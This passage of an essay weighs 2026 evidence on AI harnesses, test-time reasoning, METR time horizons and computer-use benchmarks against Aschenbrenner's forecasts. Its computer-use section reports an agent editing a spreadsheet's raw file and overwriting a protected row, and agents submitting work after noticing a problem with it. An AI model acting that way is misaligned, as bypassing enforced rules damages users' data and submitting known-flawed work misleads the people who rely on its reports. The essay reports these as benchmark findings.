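*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Across 642 coding tasks, differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, differences between models 2.7 per cent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 per cent. The models' share was probably low because the three models were of similar strength, so it isn't evidence that models hardly matter. The scaffolds' small share is harder to dismiss. It probably conflicts with HAL's result because all the scaffolds here were competent coding harnesses,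 whereas HAL compared a specialised one with a general one. Once a harness gives the model what a task requires, switching to another good one may change little.

The harness can still change how many tokens a model uses. In the same experiment, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all of them. Harnesses also affect how agents fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model was running. In Goose the agents tended to reason badly, in OpenHands they failed to verify their work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they idled until time ran out.

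Most of this work is on programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is closer to office work, since it tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases. Averaged over the models, the five harnesses differed little, from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent correct, and the best had a reviewer check the answer. Some models varied more. Qwen3.8-flash-next scored highest of the four with the reviewer, at 93.6 per cent, and lowest when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1. DeepSeek's v4-flash varied by 8.3 points across harnesses, or 13 cases, while its successor, v4.1-flash, varied by only 1.9. That could mean the newer model needs less help, but the evidence that harness effects differ between models fell just short of statistical significance.

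### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

The most discussed comparison used puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark, describes turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but The Decoder reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the benchmark's launch in March 2026.

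If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1. Thinking doesn't count as an action. At launch, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. A model could therefore finish every level and still get a final score of about 63 per cent, if it took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline on each one.

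In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but otherwise had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of dropping old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, using a sixth as many output tokens.

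OpenAI stood to benefit from a better score, but its explanation was specific and ARC Prize largely accepted it. François Chollet, an ARC Prize co-founder, allowed general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs.

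ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses in September. Under ARC Prize's definitions, the Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own context management, which for Astra means preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games it doesn't publish, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

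| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

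The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best from each harness and come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points; at low effort, it is 80. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean little. The Provider Adapter harness was also faster, and it used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting.

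### Does the gap measure the model, the harness or their fit?

Astra is a better model for these games than its predecessor, Sol. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 and Astra scored 62.7. With similar context settings, Sol still reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, so good context management isn't enough by itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, changed both the model and the harness. At maximum effort, switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and switching harness adds the other 36.

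Those 36 points seem to come mostly from how closely each harness matches the model's training conditions. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, but it restores the conditions in which OpenAI says it trains its models, which the Standard harness removes. Astra's scores at different effort settings also suggest this, because it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, the model probably used much of its reasoning to reconstruct things it had already worked out. A conclusive test would require training one model with retained reasoning and another without it, then running each in both harnesses.

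ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. That is a reasonable demand for a test of general intelligence, and the harness also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. But the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to AI workers, because an employer would use a model with its normal context management, which helps it remember earlier work.

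Besides OpenAI's context management, two other systems have produced near-perfect scores, according to the companies that make them. NVIDIA reports 100 per cent for Claude Opus 5 inside its AVO agent system. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95 per cent for the same model with basic tools, a searchable log of the game, and the ability to write and run scripts. NVIDIA's result covers only the 25 public games, and FullStack, a software company, notes that NVIDIA itself cautions against treating its result and ARC Prize's 30 per cent as a controlled comparison. *Continual Harness* reports a more controlled comparison on the public games, using the same model in two harnesses. Karten's own harness scored 20.54 per cent for $774, and a rival called Hermes scored 8.25 per cent for $5,674.

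A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of the task. In tests with Duke University reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. When a person has done the difficult part, the score is a poor measure of the model's latent ability.

Training can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that the model improved much less on Witness, a private test with similar puzzles. OpenAI released Astra even later, so training on similar puzzles may also have raised its score, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained it on them.

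### How much of the gain arrived

The gain that Aschenbrenner expected from scaffolding has largely arrived for programming, and most of it now seems to come from the models themselves. The strongest evidence is that recent models do well with a minimal harness. Models have also begun to write parts of their own scaffolding, including tools that a human developer would have written in 2024. In a third harness, which let Astra run code, ARC Prize watched it write a program to find its way through a maze game, add others for combat and moving guards, and check the programs' predictions against what it saw.

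This supports premise 3, that lifting the limits needs no research breakthrough, since retained reasoning and automatic summaries are fairly ordinary ideas. It gives less support to the strong version of the argument, in which a GPT-4-level model needs only better software around it, because Sol gained a great deal from better context management but still fell far short of Astra.

The choice of harness still matters most when a task is long enough for the agent to lose track of what it has learned, or when the harness lacks a tool the task needs. Judging by the banking results, the same is true of office work in which the agent has to find the applicable rule itself, at least with some models. For ordinary coding tasks, a buyer choosing between good harnesses should probably compare costs first.

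Firms that build their own harness may impair the model's performance without noticing, a risk that buyers of a finished product mostly avoid. OpenAI says the ARC-AGI-3 episode was not the first time a public score had been surprisingly low because a generic harness dropped the model's reasoning. A firm could make the same mistake with an agent for its accounts department and, without a benchmark to compare against, might conclude that the model wasn't good enough.

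## Longer reasoning at the time of use

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning, because models of its generation do much of their work in text they write for themselves before acting. The assistants of mid-2024 wrote very little such text. Aschenbrenner's second ingredient, test-time compute, meant letting them write far more, and he estimated numerically how much that might help.

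### From minutes of thought to months

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats each token as a word of a person's inner monologue. He converts the length of a model's reasoning into working time by assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The last column below shows a check of his figures.

| Tokens of reasoning | His human equivalent | Increase over GPT-4 | At 100 tokens a minute |
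|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | none | 300 tokens = 3 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM | 3,000 = 30 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs | 24,000 = 4 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs | 240,000 = 40 hours |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 OOMs | 3 million = 12.5 weeks |

The arithmetic is correct, though one million tokens comes to only about four weeks. The rate is a guess, but an error of a factor of two would matter little because the rows are a factor of ten apart. It matters more that a working month includes reading, talking to colleagues and waiting for replies as well as monologue.

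The table also gives only the length of the thinking, and a model can write a million tokens without making progress. Aschenbrenner knew that the long context windows of 2024 mostly helped models read long texts rather than write them.

### An exchange rate from a board game

To estimate how much the extra thinking would help, he used a result from Jones (2021), who trained AlphaZero programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to link two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. An AlphaZero program has a neural network that estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win from a given position. A search procedure then uses those estimates to explore possible continuations before the program picks a move. Jones could make a program stronger either by training the network for longer or by letting the search examine more positions each turn.

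Training and search could be traded for each other at a steady rate. On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times more training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, so about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute (log₁₀ 15) replaced one OOM of training. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions adds 4 OOMs of test-time compute, which at that rate would replace about 3.3 OOMs of training (4 ÷ 1.2). Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 3 and compares it to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

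He said only that this would follow if language models behaved similarly, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Jones's searches examined between 1 and 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so an increase of 4 OOMs goes about 20 times beyond the largest search. Jones also warned that such smooth scaling might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are also board games. In all these games, the program knows the rules exactly, can try out any move without risk, and finds out for certain who won. A manager choosing between two reorganisation plans can't try each one hundreds of times before deciding.

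The philosopher Toby Ord gave a wider range for AI models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He wrote that one more OOM of inference (running a trained model) often improves results as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining, and suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb. At that rate, four OOMs of inference would be worth 2.8 OOMs of pretraining, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. However, Ord's range relies partly on Jones, so it isn't independent support.

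Ord also pointed out that many techniques for using more inference stop improving results beyond some point. If a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual compute, most of it might not have improved the answer. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depended on whether developers could train models to keep making progress as they wrote more.

### How o1 and o3 learned to reason

OpenAI showed that this was possible with o1, its first reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024, three months after the essay. The company hasn't published its full recipe, but a simple example shows how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach a model to reason:

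1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several chains of thought, say eight. It picks tokens partly at random, so the eight attempts differ.
2. A program checks the final answers. If two are right, those attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, for an average of 0.25.
3. Training compares each attempt with the average. The two right attempts are 0.75 above it, so training makes their tokens more likely. The six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so training makes theirs somewhat less likely.
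4. The process repeats with many other problems.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out examples of good reasoning. If the model gets more answers right when it double-checks its sums, training makes double-checking more common, and the same goes for planning or abandoning a dead end. Aschenbrenner hoped reinforcement learning would teach these skills, but it took enough training to raise the question of whether the gain still counts as unhobbling.

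The procedure also wastes a lot of computation. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing. It learns little even from a successful attempt, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explained in an early 2026 podcast episode. A chain of thought may run to hundreds of pages, and the check returns only "right" or "wrong", without showing which step made the difference.

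OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute the model used on each problem. Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute.

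In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the puzzle test that led to ARC-AGI-3, o3 scored between 76 and 88 per cent at different settings, while o1 had scored between 25 and 32. Ord notes that o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest model in the comparison, without reaching a plateau. That increase of 4 OOMs matches the one in Aschenbrenner's table and came within about six months of his essay. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because o3 also had better training than o1-mini.

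One sceptic changed their mind at this point. In 2024, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong had called test-time compute both the weakest and the most essential part of the essay's plan. The commenter thought it essential because long context windows and full access to a computer would be of limited use to a model that couldn't keep track of what it was doing. But Aschenbrenner proposed that models write vastly more tokens while staying on track, which the commenter saw as assuming a solution to the very problem he needed to solve. The commenter also doubted that anyone yet had the "new kind of training" mentioned in a footnote.

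On 22 December 2024, two days after the o3 announcement, the commenter added a note conceding that more compute at the time of use did seem to produce better reasoning. The original criticism was a fair reading of the essay, but OpenAI had evidently been closer to a solution than the essay revealed. The commenter conceded only the point about reasoning, and had also doubted that a chatbot could easily become an agent.

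### How long a task can models finish?

Competition problems and puzzles are short, so they can't show whether a model will stay on course through a long project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. In the paper behind that post, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

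METR first establishes how long a skilled person needs for each task, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The hours in the measure are the person's, not the model's, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may take far less than 12 hours over the task.

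The table combines METR's figures with the o1 value that Lee took from METR's chart for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
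| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew by a factor of at least 270, or about eight doublings in three years. Sixteen hours is two working days, which falls between the half-day and week rows of Aschenbrenner's table. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which would take between three and four more doublings. At the average pace since GPT-4, models would reach it around the middle of 2027, before his deadline. But that extrapolation depends on a measurement that was already close to its limits by early 2026.

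### Limits of the measurement

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Even after METR added longer tasks, its 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the resulting figures were not robust.

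Earlier estimates have also changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A correction in March then cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The 214-minute estimate for GPT-5 predates that correction.

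An outside check suggests that the trend is more dependable than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

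Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. So a model's horizon could rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and o1's was just above it. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1, the first reasoning model, therefore probably exaggerates how much better o1 was, while the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is a bigger improvement than it looks on the chart.

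Critics also make the broader objection that the tasks are unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program can score every task, the model never has to deal with other people or agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the chart covers only software, that succeeding half the time is a low standard (horizons at 80 per cent success are much shorter), and that a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years. He also attributes much of the recent gain to tools and harnesses. Aschenbrenner expected tools and scaffolding to contribute much of the improvement, so that point fits his argument, but the criticism of the choice of tasks does affect it.

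OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work suggest that an agent's measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 agents succeeded on their own in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore a few hours at most on this work, compared with METR's figure of at least 16 hours for a model tested seven months earlier. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

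In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the overstatement, but the pace of progress is harder to judge. In March, agents succeeded in 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. They are improving, but much more slowly than Naam's critics would need to show that METR's fastest trend holds on real work.

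METR changed its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer reasoning seems to have helped most where a model can tell whether it is getting closer to the answer.

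### Projects that would take people months

Some individual projects have gone far beyond the measured horizons. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described porting it with AI agents. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. To read every line in eight-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, so the agents must have done most of the work without anyone looking closely at each line.

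In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Opus 4.6 had made that look much too low. The model could solve 14 of the test suite's 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours at least sometimes, though it solved only four reliably. Cotra also mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, or ported a large game, all of which would take a person weeks or months.

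These projects are the best match so far for the forecast's claim about weeks of independent work. They also have an unusually precise goal. When agents port a program, the old version defines what the new one should do, and they can test one against the other as often as they like. An office worker preparing next year's budget has no finished copy to compare it with.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of work

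A model may write more tokens because it is making progress or because it is lost, but Aschenbrenner's table counts them all like hours of work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher with far fewer tokens once it could keep its reasoning. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent either. *AI in 2025* notes that GPT-5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4o but often used far more than four times as many tokens, so a task could cost more.

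Models can also do a surprising amount without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a person would need 1,500 to 4,000 tokens of thought for tasks of that length. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set, but it still shows that a count of written tokens leaves out much of the work a model does.

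A firm comparing an agent with an employee would learn more from the cost of each task that passes review, counting failed attempts and the reviewer's time.

### Was the gain a one-off?

Ord has argued that progress from longer reasoning can't continue as it began. Models had almost no thinking time before 2024, so developers could afford to multiply it many times over. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, models could go from nothing to a minute per question, but the world doesn't have enough chips for them to spend 10 or 100 minutes on ordinary questions. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seems to have come from giving them longer to think. Some agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer.

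Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, thinking time costs money with every use. Ord points out that if a company scales up inference a hundredfold, it can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first AI systems able to do a person's job might then cost more than employing that person, which would be a serious problem for the drop-in worker even if the technology worked as Aschenbrenner hoped.

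Ord also expects trouble with training models to reason better, the obvious alternative to making them reason for longer, because reinforcement learning uses compute so inefficiently. Developers gained a lot by scaling it up from almost nothing, but they can't easily scale it up another thousandfold. *METR Time Horizons* makes a related forecast that horizons, which had been growing about tenfold a year, would probably grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of all compute spending.

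Epoch AI's measurements partly support each side. Its index of AI capabilities rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so progress had not stalled, but 80,000 Hours suspects that much of the acceleration came from the increase in thinking time that Ord considers unrepeatable. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three measures, which were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress didn't clearly speed up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, though it had too little early data for a firm conclusion.

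One better reply to Ord than the index is that thinking gets cheaper. Aschenbrenner reports that in the year or so after GPT-4's release, the price of output from models of that level fell by a factor of four. If prices kept falling at that rate, a firm could buy ten times as much thinking for the same money after about 20 months. This is slower than the jump from o1-mini to o3, but it can happen more than once.

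Another is that developers can train a model on the results of longer thinking, as Ord himself explains with the example of AlphaGo Zero. This Go program started with a network that suggested moves, and a search that used the network thousands of times per move made the program play much better. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves, so that it could find similar moves without searching. The improved network made the next round of search stronger still. If the same approach works for language models, a developer can pay for long reasoning once, during training, and users get some of the benefit without paying for it on every question.

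Astra's results without a chain of thought suggest that something of the kind has happened. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers behind the test had predicted that horizons without written reasoning might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was probably at or near 30 minutes in 2026. Longer written reasoning can't explain that result, because Astra did no written reasoning. *AI in 2025* had judged that models' ability per token rose only a little that year, which was consistent with Ord's case, but Astra's improvement fits his case much less well.

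The argument about cost remains stronger than the argument about a slowdown. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI can run its own models for less, but few companies could justify paying customer prices for that much use.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR compared spending on agents with spending on human labour. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, the best agents, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only for budgets up to $3,300 at most, and that some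 models were not better value at any budget. The human costs are very uncertain and newer models may do better, but on this task an employer who wanted a large improvement would still have done better to pay a person.

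## Operating a computer like a person

Computer use, which Aschenbrenner thought the most straightforward of his three ingredients, came more slowly than he expected. The first models to operate a desktop, in late 2024, failed most of the time even on short tasks, and no general-purpose model outscored people on such tasks until March 2026. In November 2026, the best systems still failed to complete more than half of the jobs that typically take a person over an hour.

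### From a screenshot to a click

A computer-use agent runs in the same kind of loop as any other agent, but its tools are a mouse and keyboard, and each action returns a picture of the screen. Suppose it has to enter a taxi fare in an expenses form.

1. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, along with the request and the history so far.
2. The model finds the empty box for the amount and writes an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top.
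3. The harness moves the pointer there, clicks, waits for the page to respond and captures a new screenshot.
4. The model checks that the cursor is in the right box and writes the next action, which types the fare. The loop continues until the model reports that it has submitted the form.

A model may recognise the right button and still give coordinates that miss it, especially in professional software with dozens of tiny icons. Models have become much better at giving the right coordinates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating things on a screen, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9. But Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, still counts bad clicks among the important failures of current models, along with actions unrelated to the step at hand.

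A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the model acts on it. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes a hotel booking page with a pop-up that drifts across the screen. A person would close it almost without thinking. The agent located the close button correctly, but the pop-up had moved before the click arrived.

Long tasks also require the agent to keep track of information that is no longer visible. If it read a receipt a hundred steps ago, the amount must still be in its history or notes. Yuan and colleagues found that agents often kept such details only in their compressed reasoning and had lost them by the time they filled in the final form.

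Agents also have to recover from their mistakes. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins a task, an agent that makes such a mistake once in every 100 actions will finish only about 5 per cent of 300-action tasks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). People constantly make mistakes on computers, but they notice and undo them. The agents that Yuan and colleagues studied devoted less than 7 per cent of their activity to recovery and repair, and sometimes submitted work after noticing a problem with it.

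Developers can speed up the loop by letting the model issue several actions before it looks again. With this setting, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 rounds of looking and acting per task instead of 190, and did slightly better. But the model can't see what its first action did before it commits to the second.

### Connectors and the command line

Much office software has an interface meant for other programs, and a connector is a tool that lets a model use it. To add a meeting to a calendar through the screen, an agent must open the page, find the date, fill in several boxes and check the result. With a connector, it sends one structured request with the title, time and guests, and receives a confirmation or an error message as text. Command-line access similarly lets an agent rename 400 invoices with one typed command, without the risk of clicking the wrong button.

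Some products therefore use the screen only as a last resort. Anthropic's Claude Cowork takes over the mouse and keyboard only when no connector exists. Models also differ in how much they use the screen when other methods are available. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 put 78 per cent of its effort into code, direct requests to software and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen.

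Bypassing the screen also has risks, because applications often enforce rules there, such as locked cells and compulsory fields, that don't apply when an agent edits the raw file. In one task, an agent had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible spreadsheet and kept the row intact, though it missed one of the approvals.

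Connectors don't remove the need for a capable model. An earlier generation of models scored at most 49.5 per cent on OSWorld-MCP, a test that gave them both connectors and the screen.

The choice between clicks and structured requests matters little for premise 3, that developers can lift the limits without a research breakthrough, because an employer who wants a meeting booked only needs it to be in the calendar. The choice matters more for premise 5, that a drop-in worker requires little reorganisation. Someone has to build each connector, give it permission to use the firm's data and keep it working, which is the sort of tedious work that Aschenbrenner expected a drop-in worker to avoid. Slack or Google Calendar requires little of this work per firm, since thousands of firms can share one connector. A supplier's ageing order portal, or a program that only one firm uses, requires more.

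TechRadar made a related point about Astra, that good screen control could save businesses from needing custom connectors. Where a connector already exists, using it seems to me a fair substitute for controlling the screen. For other programs, the argument still depends on screen control, and models have probably had the least practice with those programs.

### Short tasks: OSWorld

The usual measure of progress is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks involving web pages, files and desktop applications. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, each task begins from a saved copy of a computer's state, with certain files and windows open. The agent receives an instruction, views screenshots, and acts with clicks and keystrokes. A script then checks the machine's final state to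 determine whether the agent succeeded.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop. It scored 14.9 per cent, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. Future Humanism (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75 per cent in March 2026, just above the human score of 72.4. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0 per cent and a specialised system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent 90.2, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

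The human and model scores are less comparable than they appear. XLANG Lab revised the benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified, and gentic.news says the revision fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks. The human score comes from the original set, so the models that passed it were tested on a somewhat different one. XLANG Lab also lets testers leave out eight tasks that need manual setup, and Steel.dev's *OSWorld* warns that published scores come from several variants of the benchmark.

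Checking the final state can also hide how an agent got there. Dong divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and had AI judges assess whether agents met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent by this method and 83.4 on OSWorld. The lower figure might reflect careless steps that didn't spoil the outcome, or legitimate shortcuts that skipped some of the goals.

The more serious limitation is that the tasks are small. A typical one takes a person about two minutes, and most involve a single application. Beating people at these tasks is an achievement for a model that sees only screenshots, but a remote worker's job involves more than isolated short tasks.

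### Longer jobs: OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test longer work. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses for an employee. It must follow a PDF guide, operate an old-fashioned claims portal, match emailed receipts with bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the employee about, and a simulated user can answer.

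Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, but fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Much of the difficulty came from length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44 per cent were hard for agents and only 11 per cent were easy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks, carry over only partly to general computer use.

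They attribute most of the failures to agents forgetting stated requirements, overlooking information that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking their work, rather than to trouble with clicking or coding. A model that read the screen and clicked perfectly could still make all of these mistakes.

The agents were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and fully completed 20.6% of tasks, or roughly $350 per completed task. That excludes the cost of having someone check which tasks were right.

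### What 72.6 per cent means

OpenAI's September announcement of Astra gives a partial score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which is not comparable with the full-completion score of 20.6 per cent. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim has the correct account code. Full completion requires every checkpoint to pass, as Epoch AI explains, whereas the partial score is the average share that passes.

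An agent's partial score can be far higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95 per cent, but it would fully complete only 25 per cent of tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). In practice, failures cluster in particular tasks, so Opus 4.8 could fully complete a fifth of the tasks with a partial score of only 54.8.

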